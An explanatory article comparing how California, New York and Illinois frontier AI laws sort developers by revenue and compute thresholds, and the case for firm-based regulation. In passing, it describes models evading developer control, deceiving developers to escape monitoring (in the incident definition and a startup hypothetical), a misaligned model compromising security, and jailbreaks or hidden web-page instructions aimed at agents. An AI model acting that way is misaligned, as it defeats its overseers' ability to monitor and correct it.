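# Revenue Thresholds and Model-Risk Tiers in Frontier AI Laws

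## How an AI law decides which developers it covers

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Each law has to define which developers it covers. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that earns almost nothing is therefore exempt from those duties, even if its model is as capable as one from a company that earns $5 billion a year. Some scholars agree that duties should depend on characteristics of the firm, while others would base them on the danger of the model or on both.

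### The models and the harms

The laws concern foundation models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude qualify, but a program that only filters spam does not.

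Many foundation models are small and cheap, so the laws also need a way to identify the most powerful ones. All three states use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs (floating-point operations), used to train a model. This differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (604,800 seconds).

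Under SB 53, a foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. That is roughly the work of 20,000 A100 chips running at top speed for six months. This is only a rough estimate, because newer chips are faster and no chip sustains its top speed through a whole training run. The Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that no model on the market had reached it at the time.

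Regulators count the operations used to train a model because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found patterns, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Models with lower error are usually more capable, and some capabilities are as useful for harm as for good. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or help a criminal break in.

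The harms these laws aim to prevent are rare and very large. SB 53 calls them catastrophic risks: foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
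- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Information the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form does not count. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs through June 2026, shows that every U.S. frontier bill covers weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and most cover loss of control. The European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

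### Four kinds of trigger

Neither developers nor regulators can tell with confidence which AI models are likely to cause a catastrophe. Legislators therefore write a trigger, a measurable condition that stands in for that risk and brings a developer or model under a legal duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Such rules are common outside AI. U.S. labor law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

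Four kinds of trigger matter in the debate over frontier AI.

- A revenue test measures a company's gross revenue over a year, whatever the source of the money.
- A spending test measures what a company pays to develop AI, either for a single model or across a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.
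- A compute test measures the operations that went into training a model.
- A capability test measures what a model can do, for example whether it can help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

An AI law could also set a threshold based on a model's number of users, though the three state laws do not. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, singles out services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

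Compute, revenue and capability tests are all proxies to some degree, which is not in itself an objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critical of compute tests, grant that the law relies on proxies all the time. A proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it follows the thing it stands for. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and that rules with several such layers easily drift from their purpose. Revenue adds another layer if legislators mean it as a sign of danger, since it shows at most that a company could pay for a large training run. A capability test is the closest proxy for danger but is much harder to carry out, because evaluators lack settled methods for measuring what a general-purpose model can do.

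### Missed dangers and needless burdens

A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses dangerous cases and over-inclusive when it catches harmless ones. Moving the threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other. If California lowered its revenue threshold from $500 million to $50 million, its law would cover more of the dangerous models that small firms might build, but also more harmless ones. The table shows how a revenue test treats each combination of firm and model.

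| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| **Large firm** | Covered, as intended | Covered without need (over-inclusive) |
| **Small firm** | Missed (under-inclusive) | Left alone, as intended |

Two of these cells cause little argument. Hardly anyone who supports frontier laws would exempt a rich company with a dangerous model, or impose paperwork on a poor company with a harmless one. The dispute is mainly about small firms with dangerous models. Some participants think almost no such firms exist, because training at the frontier costs so much, while others expect more of them as the cost of a given ability falls. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

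Whether a law should cover a large firm with a harmless model is also disputed, though less sharply. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. A defender of size tests can reply that a large firm can pay it, and that some of the firm's risks, such as poor security or a disloyal employee, do not depend on any one model.

The table simplifies real cases, since danger and size both come in degrees and a developer just under a threshold may differ very little from one just over it. It still helps show what each test sorts by. Revenue separates the rows, while a perfect capability test would separate the columns.

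Compute thresholds appeal to many largely because compute partly tracks both a model's risk and its developer's resources. Heim and Koessler list its correlation with risk and cost among its merits, so a threshold high enough to single out the most capable models also excludes developers without much money. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of workshops on frontier regulation, likewise noted that a high compute threshold would automatically exempt smaller developers. A fixed threshold does both only while large training runs remain expensive. As computing gets cheaper, less wealthy developers cross the threshold, and better training methods produce capable models below it.

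### Three aims of a size test

How much these errors matter depends on what the test is for. Legislators can have three aims when they include company size in a law's coverage test, and people on both sides of the debate often confuse these aims.

One aim of a company-size test is to find dangerous models. The reasoning is that only well-funded developers can afford the largest training runs, so a company's wealth helps indicate where the riskiest models are. A test with this aim has to be accurate, and each dangerous model it misses counts against it. Its accuracy depends partly on which danger legislators have in mind. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge, whose abilities nobody yet knows well, from all models above some fixed level of risk. Company size is a more plausible guide to the first group, because the developers that spend the most are at the cutting edge. The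 second group will come to include models far behind the state of the art, whose makers need not be rich.

Another aim is to spare developers who cannot bear the cost of complying. Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms "tiering", which Brock and Evans (1985) analyze in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. The usual argument for it is that fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a safety framework costs $2 million a year to write and maintain regardless of the company's size, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 40 percent for one with $5 million. In *Does Size Matter?*, a study of small-business exemptions, Bradford adds that the benefits of regulating a firm generally grow with its size, so exempting small firms gives up little. That premise holds well enough for a restaurant or a brokerage but is much less secure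 for AI models, since a weapon made with the help of a small company's model could kill as many people as one made with the help of a large company's.

The text of SB 53 mostly reflects this second aim, sparing small developers. The legislature's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year so that the large-developer category applies to "well-resourced" frontier developers. Neither passage treats revenue as a measure of danger. If the aim is to spare small developers, then legislators knowingly accept the risk that a small firm will have a dangerous model, and the dispute is over whether that risk is too high.

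The remaining aim of a threshold is to focus the work of scarce regulators. Few officials understand frontier AI well, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their time, attention and technical competence to stay in short supply even if money does not. A high threshold keeps the list of covered companies short. A compute threshold alone may not do this for long. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For this aim, the threshold need not cover every dangerous model, as long as it directs officials to where their work does the most good.

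These aims can conflict. Kaplow, in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019), warns that exempt small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because they are exempt and partly because the exemption draws harmful activity toward them. A rule that exempts small developers could therefore make danger harder to find. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the test to fit the law's purpose, using headcount or revenue if legislators want to shield startups and the results of model evaluations if they want to prevent misuse.

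### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier law, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, shows that the way a drafter joins two tests can greatly affect which models a law covers. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained on that scale in 2024. The second condition, a capability test, would have covered powerful models that later developers trained with less compute.

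Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators amended it repeatedly. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped the capability test. The bill now covered a newly trained model only if training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

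With the $100 million condition, the bill replaced a safeguard against covering too few models with one against covering too many. Bullock and colleagues note that the condition changed nothing at first, because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than that. It would have begun to matter once the price fell below $1 per 10^18 operations, which is $100 million divided by 10^26. At 50 cents, the bill would have exempted models trained with between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

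Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and asked in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) whether the threshold should rest on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. He then convened a group of experts, which published its report in June 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, dropped the $100 million training cost threshold, and added a test of the developer's revenue.

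## How California, New York and Illinois divide developers by revenue

California, New York and Illinois sort AI developers with the same two tests. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers have a few basic duties, but large ones have many more, and the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to them. California's duties took effect at the start of 2026. New York's and most of Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027.

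### How the revenue test works

Because all of a company's gross revenue counts, a carmaker with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model, even if it had never sold an AI product. An AI lab that had raised $10 billion from investors but earned only $50 million from customers would not qualify, because investment is not revenue. The revenue need not come from a model, so the Daily Herald was not quite right to describe the Illinois bill as covering models that generate more than $500 million a year.

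Affiliates' revenue counts too. SB 53, as archived by AGORA, defines an affiliate as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small lab controlled by a technology giant therefore counts as large, while a lab with a wealthy minority investor who does not control it is judged on its own revenue. None of the three laws defines control.

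The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status can change every January 1 even if its models stay the same. A company without a frontier model has no obligations under these laws, whatever its revenue. For example, a firm that earns $20 billion a year is not covered if its largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied most of its structure. The table sets out its duties.

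| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework"; review it every year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Website, a way to contact the developer, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework |
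| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Also none about following the framework |
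| Whistleblowers | No retaliation and no contracts that silence safety staff; notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic report on a new model lists seven facts that most companies already put on a product page, none of them about the model's risks. A developer can include them in the model card or system card it publishes with a release. Only a large developer has to tell the public what its risk assessments found.

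The core of the law is the framework, in which a large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including outside evaluation, security for the model's weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The developer must also set thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain what it does to reduce that risk.

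Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own capability test, but the test has no effect on who is covered. The state sets no minimum level of safety. It requires the company to publish a plan, and a company that ignores its plan breaks the law. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach".

The duty to report incidents applies to everyone, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It has four parts:

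- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

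The first three apply only after harm has happened. If thieves copied a small company's model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53.

The whistleblower rules are slightly broader than the rest of the law. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. The danger may come from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

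### Duties without penalties

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, penalizes "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

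Small frontier developers can commit three of those four violations, since they too must publish a report, disclose incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the state cannot seek a penalty against them under the section. No other part of the act authorizes the Attorney General to seek a court order requiring a small developer to publish its report.

Under SB 53, a safety employee can sue a frontier developer of any size that punishes them for speaking up, and a court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. The employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can also issue a temporary order against the developer while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend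 that order.

Because SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the act, an employee of a small company can tell the Attorney General that the company hid an incident and can sue if the company retaliates. But the state could not fine the company under SB 53 for hiding the incident.

SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so a small developer that lied to its customers about its model's safety could still face a claim under general rules on fraud or deceptive business practices. But those rules would apply even without SB 53, and they fit a false statement much better than a missing report. The basic duties are therefore legally binding on small developers, but there is little direct enforcement of them.

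### How California arrived at $500 million

The version of SB 53 in print on July 8, 2025 had no revenue test and relied on the compute threshold alone. The bill included a finding that this threshold captured only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If that was true, a revenue test would have been redundant.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on July 16. Its amendments deleted the finding and added a second condition, that a developer have had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to the committee's analysis, the condition was meant to spare smaller startups an undue burden, and the figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published nine days before the hearing.

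The committee also presented the change as a response to the Governor's expert group, which had called training compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The change only partly addresses that criticism. The committee joined the two conditions with "and", as the final text of SB 1047 had done, so the revenue test could only narrow the bill's coverage. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, was still not covered.

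By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, and affiliates' revenue counted toward it. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but gives no calculation for the figure. The same round of amendments created the lower tier. In July, the bill's duties had applied only to "large developers", so a company under the revenue threshold would have had none. The table shows how the changes affected developers that had trained a model above 10^26 operations.

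| Annual revenue | July 8 version | July committee amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| Over $500 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The September changes reduced the duties of mid-sized developers and brought the smallest ones back into scope. The committee said the two tiers were meant to place stricter transparency duties on better-resourced companies while holding every frontier developer to a baseline.

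Legislators weakened the bill in other ways at the same time, and several of these changes matter as much as the revenue figure:

- They removed yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to redefine the covered developers by regulation, leaving only the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations.
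- They dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They replaced public reports on the risks of internal use with confidential summaries.
- They limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Two other provisions dropped from the July text bear on whether the law regulates the company or the model. Under the July text, once a company qualified as a large developer, its safety plan had to cover its foundation models generally and explain why any were left out. The enacted law applies only to frontier models, so a large developer's smaller models fall outside the framework. The July text would also have required a developer to report the first time a model crossed one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own plan, which would have alerted the state to a new dangerous capability before anyone was hurt. The enacted definition of an incident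 does not include crossing these thresholds.

Anthropic, which backed the bill, defended the revenue test on grounds of both risk and compliance costs, writing that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which wanted further amendments, objected that a law about catastrophic risk should regulate developers according to their models rather than their size. Raising the revenue threshold had not addressed that objection, and it had exempted more developers from the law's heavier duties.

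### New York's change from spending to revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally measured a developer's size by its spending on compute rather than its revenue. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a large developer as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.

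The bill valued compute at average U.S. cloud prices when training began, so a company could not lower its total by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. The total included only each model's final training run, not experiments or failed attempts.

The original act also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, however few operations it took. An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, set no minimum cost for distilled models. Under that version, a developer counted as large only if it had spent more than $5 million on at least one frontier model and more than $100 million on all its frontier models combined.

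Even in the version that passed, the distillation clause would rarely have affected a small company. The act's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those with more than $100 million in total spending. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have owned a frontier model but had no duties under the act. To cross the threshold, it would have needed 17 such models, at a total of $102 million. The clause mattered mainly for companies that were already large, because it applied the same safety rules to their cheaper distilled models as to their biggest ones.

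Those rules were stricter than California's. The act had no tier below large developers, who had to put appropriate safeguards in place and could not release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through specified kinds of misuse or autonomous crime. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

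Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes for lawmakers to pass the following year. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that Hochul described the changes as bringing New York's approach closer to SB 53. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

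The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes much of the new text as a copy of the California law. The new article uses California's $500 million revenue test instead of the compute-spending test, and omits the distillation clause and the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk.

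The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's and New York's laws now have the same scope, apart from a few qualifiers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges.

New York kept or added several rules of its own. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers' frameworks must also describe "in detail" how the developers handle the ten subjects, whereas California requires only a description of their approach.

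Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, which the act does not limit to large developers.

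The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The new office can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The daily penalty provision refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. Only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the penalty probably applies only to them.

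Small developers face even less legal risk in New York than in California. The amended act has no whistleblower section and bars private lawsuits over violations. An employee of a small developer who reported a hidden incident would have to rely on other laws for any protection.

### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (now Public Act 104-0538), on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify it as the first of the three laws to require independent audits (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

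The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines frontier developer and large frontier developer in substantially the same way as California does, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Every frontier developer must publish the basic report on a new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers' rights. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

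In Illinois, large developers have the same additional duties as in California. They also need a disclosure statement like New York's, which they must renew every year. After January 1, 2027, they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The framework and audit requirements begin on January 1, 2028.

A large developer hires an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and public statements. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

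The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its duties, including its promises in the framework, but the auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe.

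Illinois's penalties follow New York's pattern. Only large developers face them, and the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit. For small developers, Illinois falls between the other two states. Its whistleblower rules cover them, but the act lacks California's provisions on attorney's fees, burden of proof and court orders, and it creates no private right to sue. To sue, an employee would have to use the state's existing Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves intact.

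| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
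| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Published framework | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Disclosure statement | None | Large only, every two years | Large only, every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large only, every year |
| Whistleblower rules | All frontier developers | None | All frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
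| Civil penalty for small developers | None | None | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else. A large developer would then follow the strictest version of each rule, which means New York's or Illinois's deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois's audit requirement.

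### One startup in three states

To see how the tests work over time, suppose a startup with no affiliates trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in early 2026, offers it across the country, and releases an improved version every year. Its revenue is $80 million a year in 2025 and 2026, then $600 million in 2027.

| Year | Revenue that counts | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
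| 2026 | $80 million (from 2025) | Basic duties | Law not yet in effect | Law not yet in effect |
| 2027 | $80 million (from 2026) | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| 2028 | $600 million (from 2027) | All duties | All duties, including disclosure statement | All duties, including disclosure statement and audit |

In 2026, only California's law applies to the startup. It must publish the seven basic facts about its model, report any critical safety incident within 15 days, make no false statements about catastrophic risk, and leave its safety staff free to report dangers. It doesn't need a safety framework, and if it has tested whether the model can help build a biological weapon, it doesn't have to disclose the results.

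In 2027 the developer owes similar duties in all three states, with two differences. It now has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois, and New York's act contains no whistleblower rules. Its revenue passes $500 million that year, but its legal status stays the same until December 31.

On January 1, 2028, the startup becomes a large frontier developer in all three states. It must have a published framework, include risk assessments in its reports on new models, and send the three states summaries of the risks of using its models internally. California and Illinois require it to give its safety staff an anonymous reporting channel. New York and Illinois require it to file disclosure statements and pay a share of the states' administrative costs. Neither California nor New York gives a newly large developer extra time to write its framework. Illinois's audit requirement applies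 to the startup 90 days later, on March 31, 2028.

If the $600 million had instead come in 2026, the startup would have counted as a large developer from January 1, 2027. It would have needed frameworks in California and New York that year. Illinois would have required a disclosure statement at once, but no framework or audit until 2028.

The penalties change as sharply as the duties. Suppose the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, and the startup never reports it. In 2027, the startup would be breaking the law in all three states but would owe no civil penalty. In 2028, each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a total of up to $3 million, or 0.5% of the startup's $600 million revenue. A second unreported incident could bring up to $7 million in penalties, because the maximum rises to $3 million in New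 York and Illinois and stays at $1 million in California.

Under New York's original spending test, the startup would have been a large developer from the beginning, facing penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation despite having only $80 million in revenue. At $1 per 10^18 operations, its first model would have cost $200 million in compute, twice the threshold, and any price above 50 cents would still have put it over. Under the amended act, the same company with the same model has only the basic duties.

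A developer can also return to the basic tier if its revenue falls. If the startup's revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, it would return to that tier in all three states on January 1, 2029. It could then stop maintaining its framework and publishing its risk assessments, even if its newest model were its most capable yet.

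## The view that duties should follow the firm

The startup's duties grew in 2028 because its revenue had risen, regardless of any change to its model. Supporters of entity-based regulation agree that a law's coverage should depend on the company. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, made the fullest case for this view in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper. They would measure a company by its spending on AI research rather than its revenue, so only part of their case supports the state laws.

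### Risks that belong to the company

Their central premise is that much of the danger comes from a company's conduct, which no description of a single model can capture. They give several examples:

- A foreign adversary steals an algorithmic secret, such as an unpublished training method, and builds powerful models of its own.
- An employee whom the company failed to vet sabotages its safety systems.
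- The company quietly abolishes an internal check that it had set up against such dangers.

A regulator could test every model the company owned and still miss all three.

Other risks involve models but depend on how the company uses them. A developer might have a powerful model trade on financial markets. The harm would then also depend on the staff, strategies and software around the model. Or it might run hundreds of small models in parallel, each below a compute threshold but together as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

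Failures can also spread within a company. If a developer uses a misaligned model, one that acts against the developer's intentions, to train new models and monitor the company's computer security, the fault could compromise both.

Events in 2026 made this premise more persuasive. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so a law that applied only at release would have applied too late. The incidents are good evidence that development itself needs rules, but weaker evidence about which companies a law should cover, since legislators could impose the same rules on anyone with a sufficiently capable model.

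In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to a later post by Ball, Stout (2026) suggests asking where a risk attaches and whether a proposed rule targets that point. By that standard, the risk that a training method will be stolen clearly attaches to the firm. The risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon attaches mainly to the model, especially if anyone can download it.

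### The comparison with banks and drugs

U.S. law regulates drugs mainly product by product, but it regulates many banks and insurers as companies, with requirements that vary by size. Ball and Ramakrishnan see good reasons for the difference. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, while financial products change quickly. Once a drug maker has shipped a pill, nothing the company does later will normally make that pill more dangerous, but a bank provides a continuing service, and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

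Supporters of this view think frontier AI is more like banking. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers has to keep defending it, because attackers find new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and can hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent will read. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on the system, a successful attack could do great damage even if the model could never help build a weapon. A test before release cannot settle whether such a system is safe, because its safety depends partly on what the company does afterward. A supervisor who continues to monitor the company has a chance to catch later failures.

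The comparison works best for models that a company hosts itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor every copy or repair its safeguards, so supervising the developer does less to control the continuing risk.

Neither the financial industry nor the drug industry is regulated in only one way. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that consumer protection laws regulate particular financial products. In a comment on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a reader pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration also audits drug makers' procedures against prescribed manufacturing standards. The comparison is therefore a good argument for supervising AI companies, but a weaker argument for supervising them instead of regulating their models.

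### Why companies are a steadier target

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a law based on companies to need fewer updates. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It performed better when it used more computing power for each answer, and a training compute threshold does not count that power. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and math but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

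The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States, and they expect legislators without technical training to follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models. Ball was still skeptical of model thresholds in June 2026. He bet that federal officials would fail to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations, in a remark quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*.

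A law based on companies can also avoid defining a "new" model. SB 53 leaves large developers to explain how they decide when a modified model needs a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies that a company has found in any of its models, with extra reports on major decisions in between. Reporting would then not depend on whether the company called a change an update or a new model.

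Finally, they argue that a high threshold eases the burden on small companies and on the limited number of officials, and reduces the risk that compliance costs will push startups out and leave the market to the biggest developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier regulation to help the public and policymakers understand risks that experts cannot yet define or measure well. They therefore prefer a trigger that does not require anyone to first decide which models are dangerous.

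### A threshold of $1 billion in research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any person or company that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and diverse data sets. Its stated or foreseeable aim must be a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and match or surpass typical human reasoning. They offer the wording only as an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

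This test depends on what a company is trying to build, so it counts failed experiments and researchers' salaries, which New York's original spending test did not. The company would not have to assign each operation to a particular model, but it would have to separate its general-purpose AI research from its other work. The sample wording has no rule for an engineer or a data center that serves both.

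Because planned spending counts, the law could apply to a company before it has a model or a customer. A new lab that raised $3 billion in January and budgeted $1.5 billion for research that year would be covered at once. However, the wording does not define a plan, so a company could argue that an informal forecast does not count as one.

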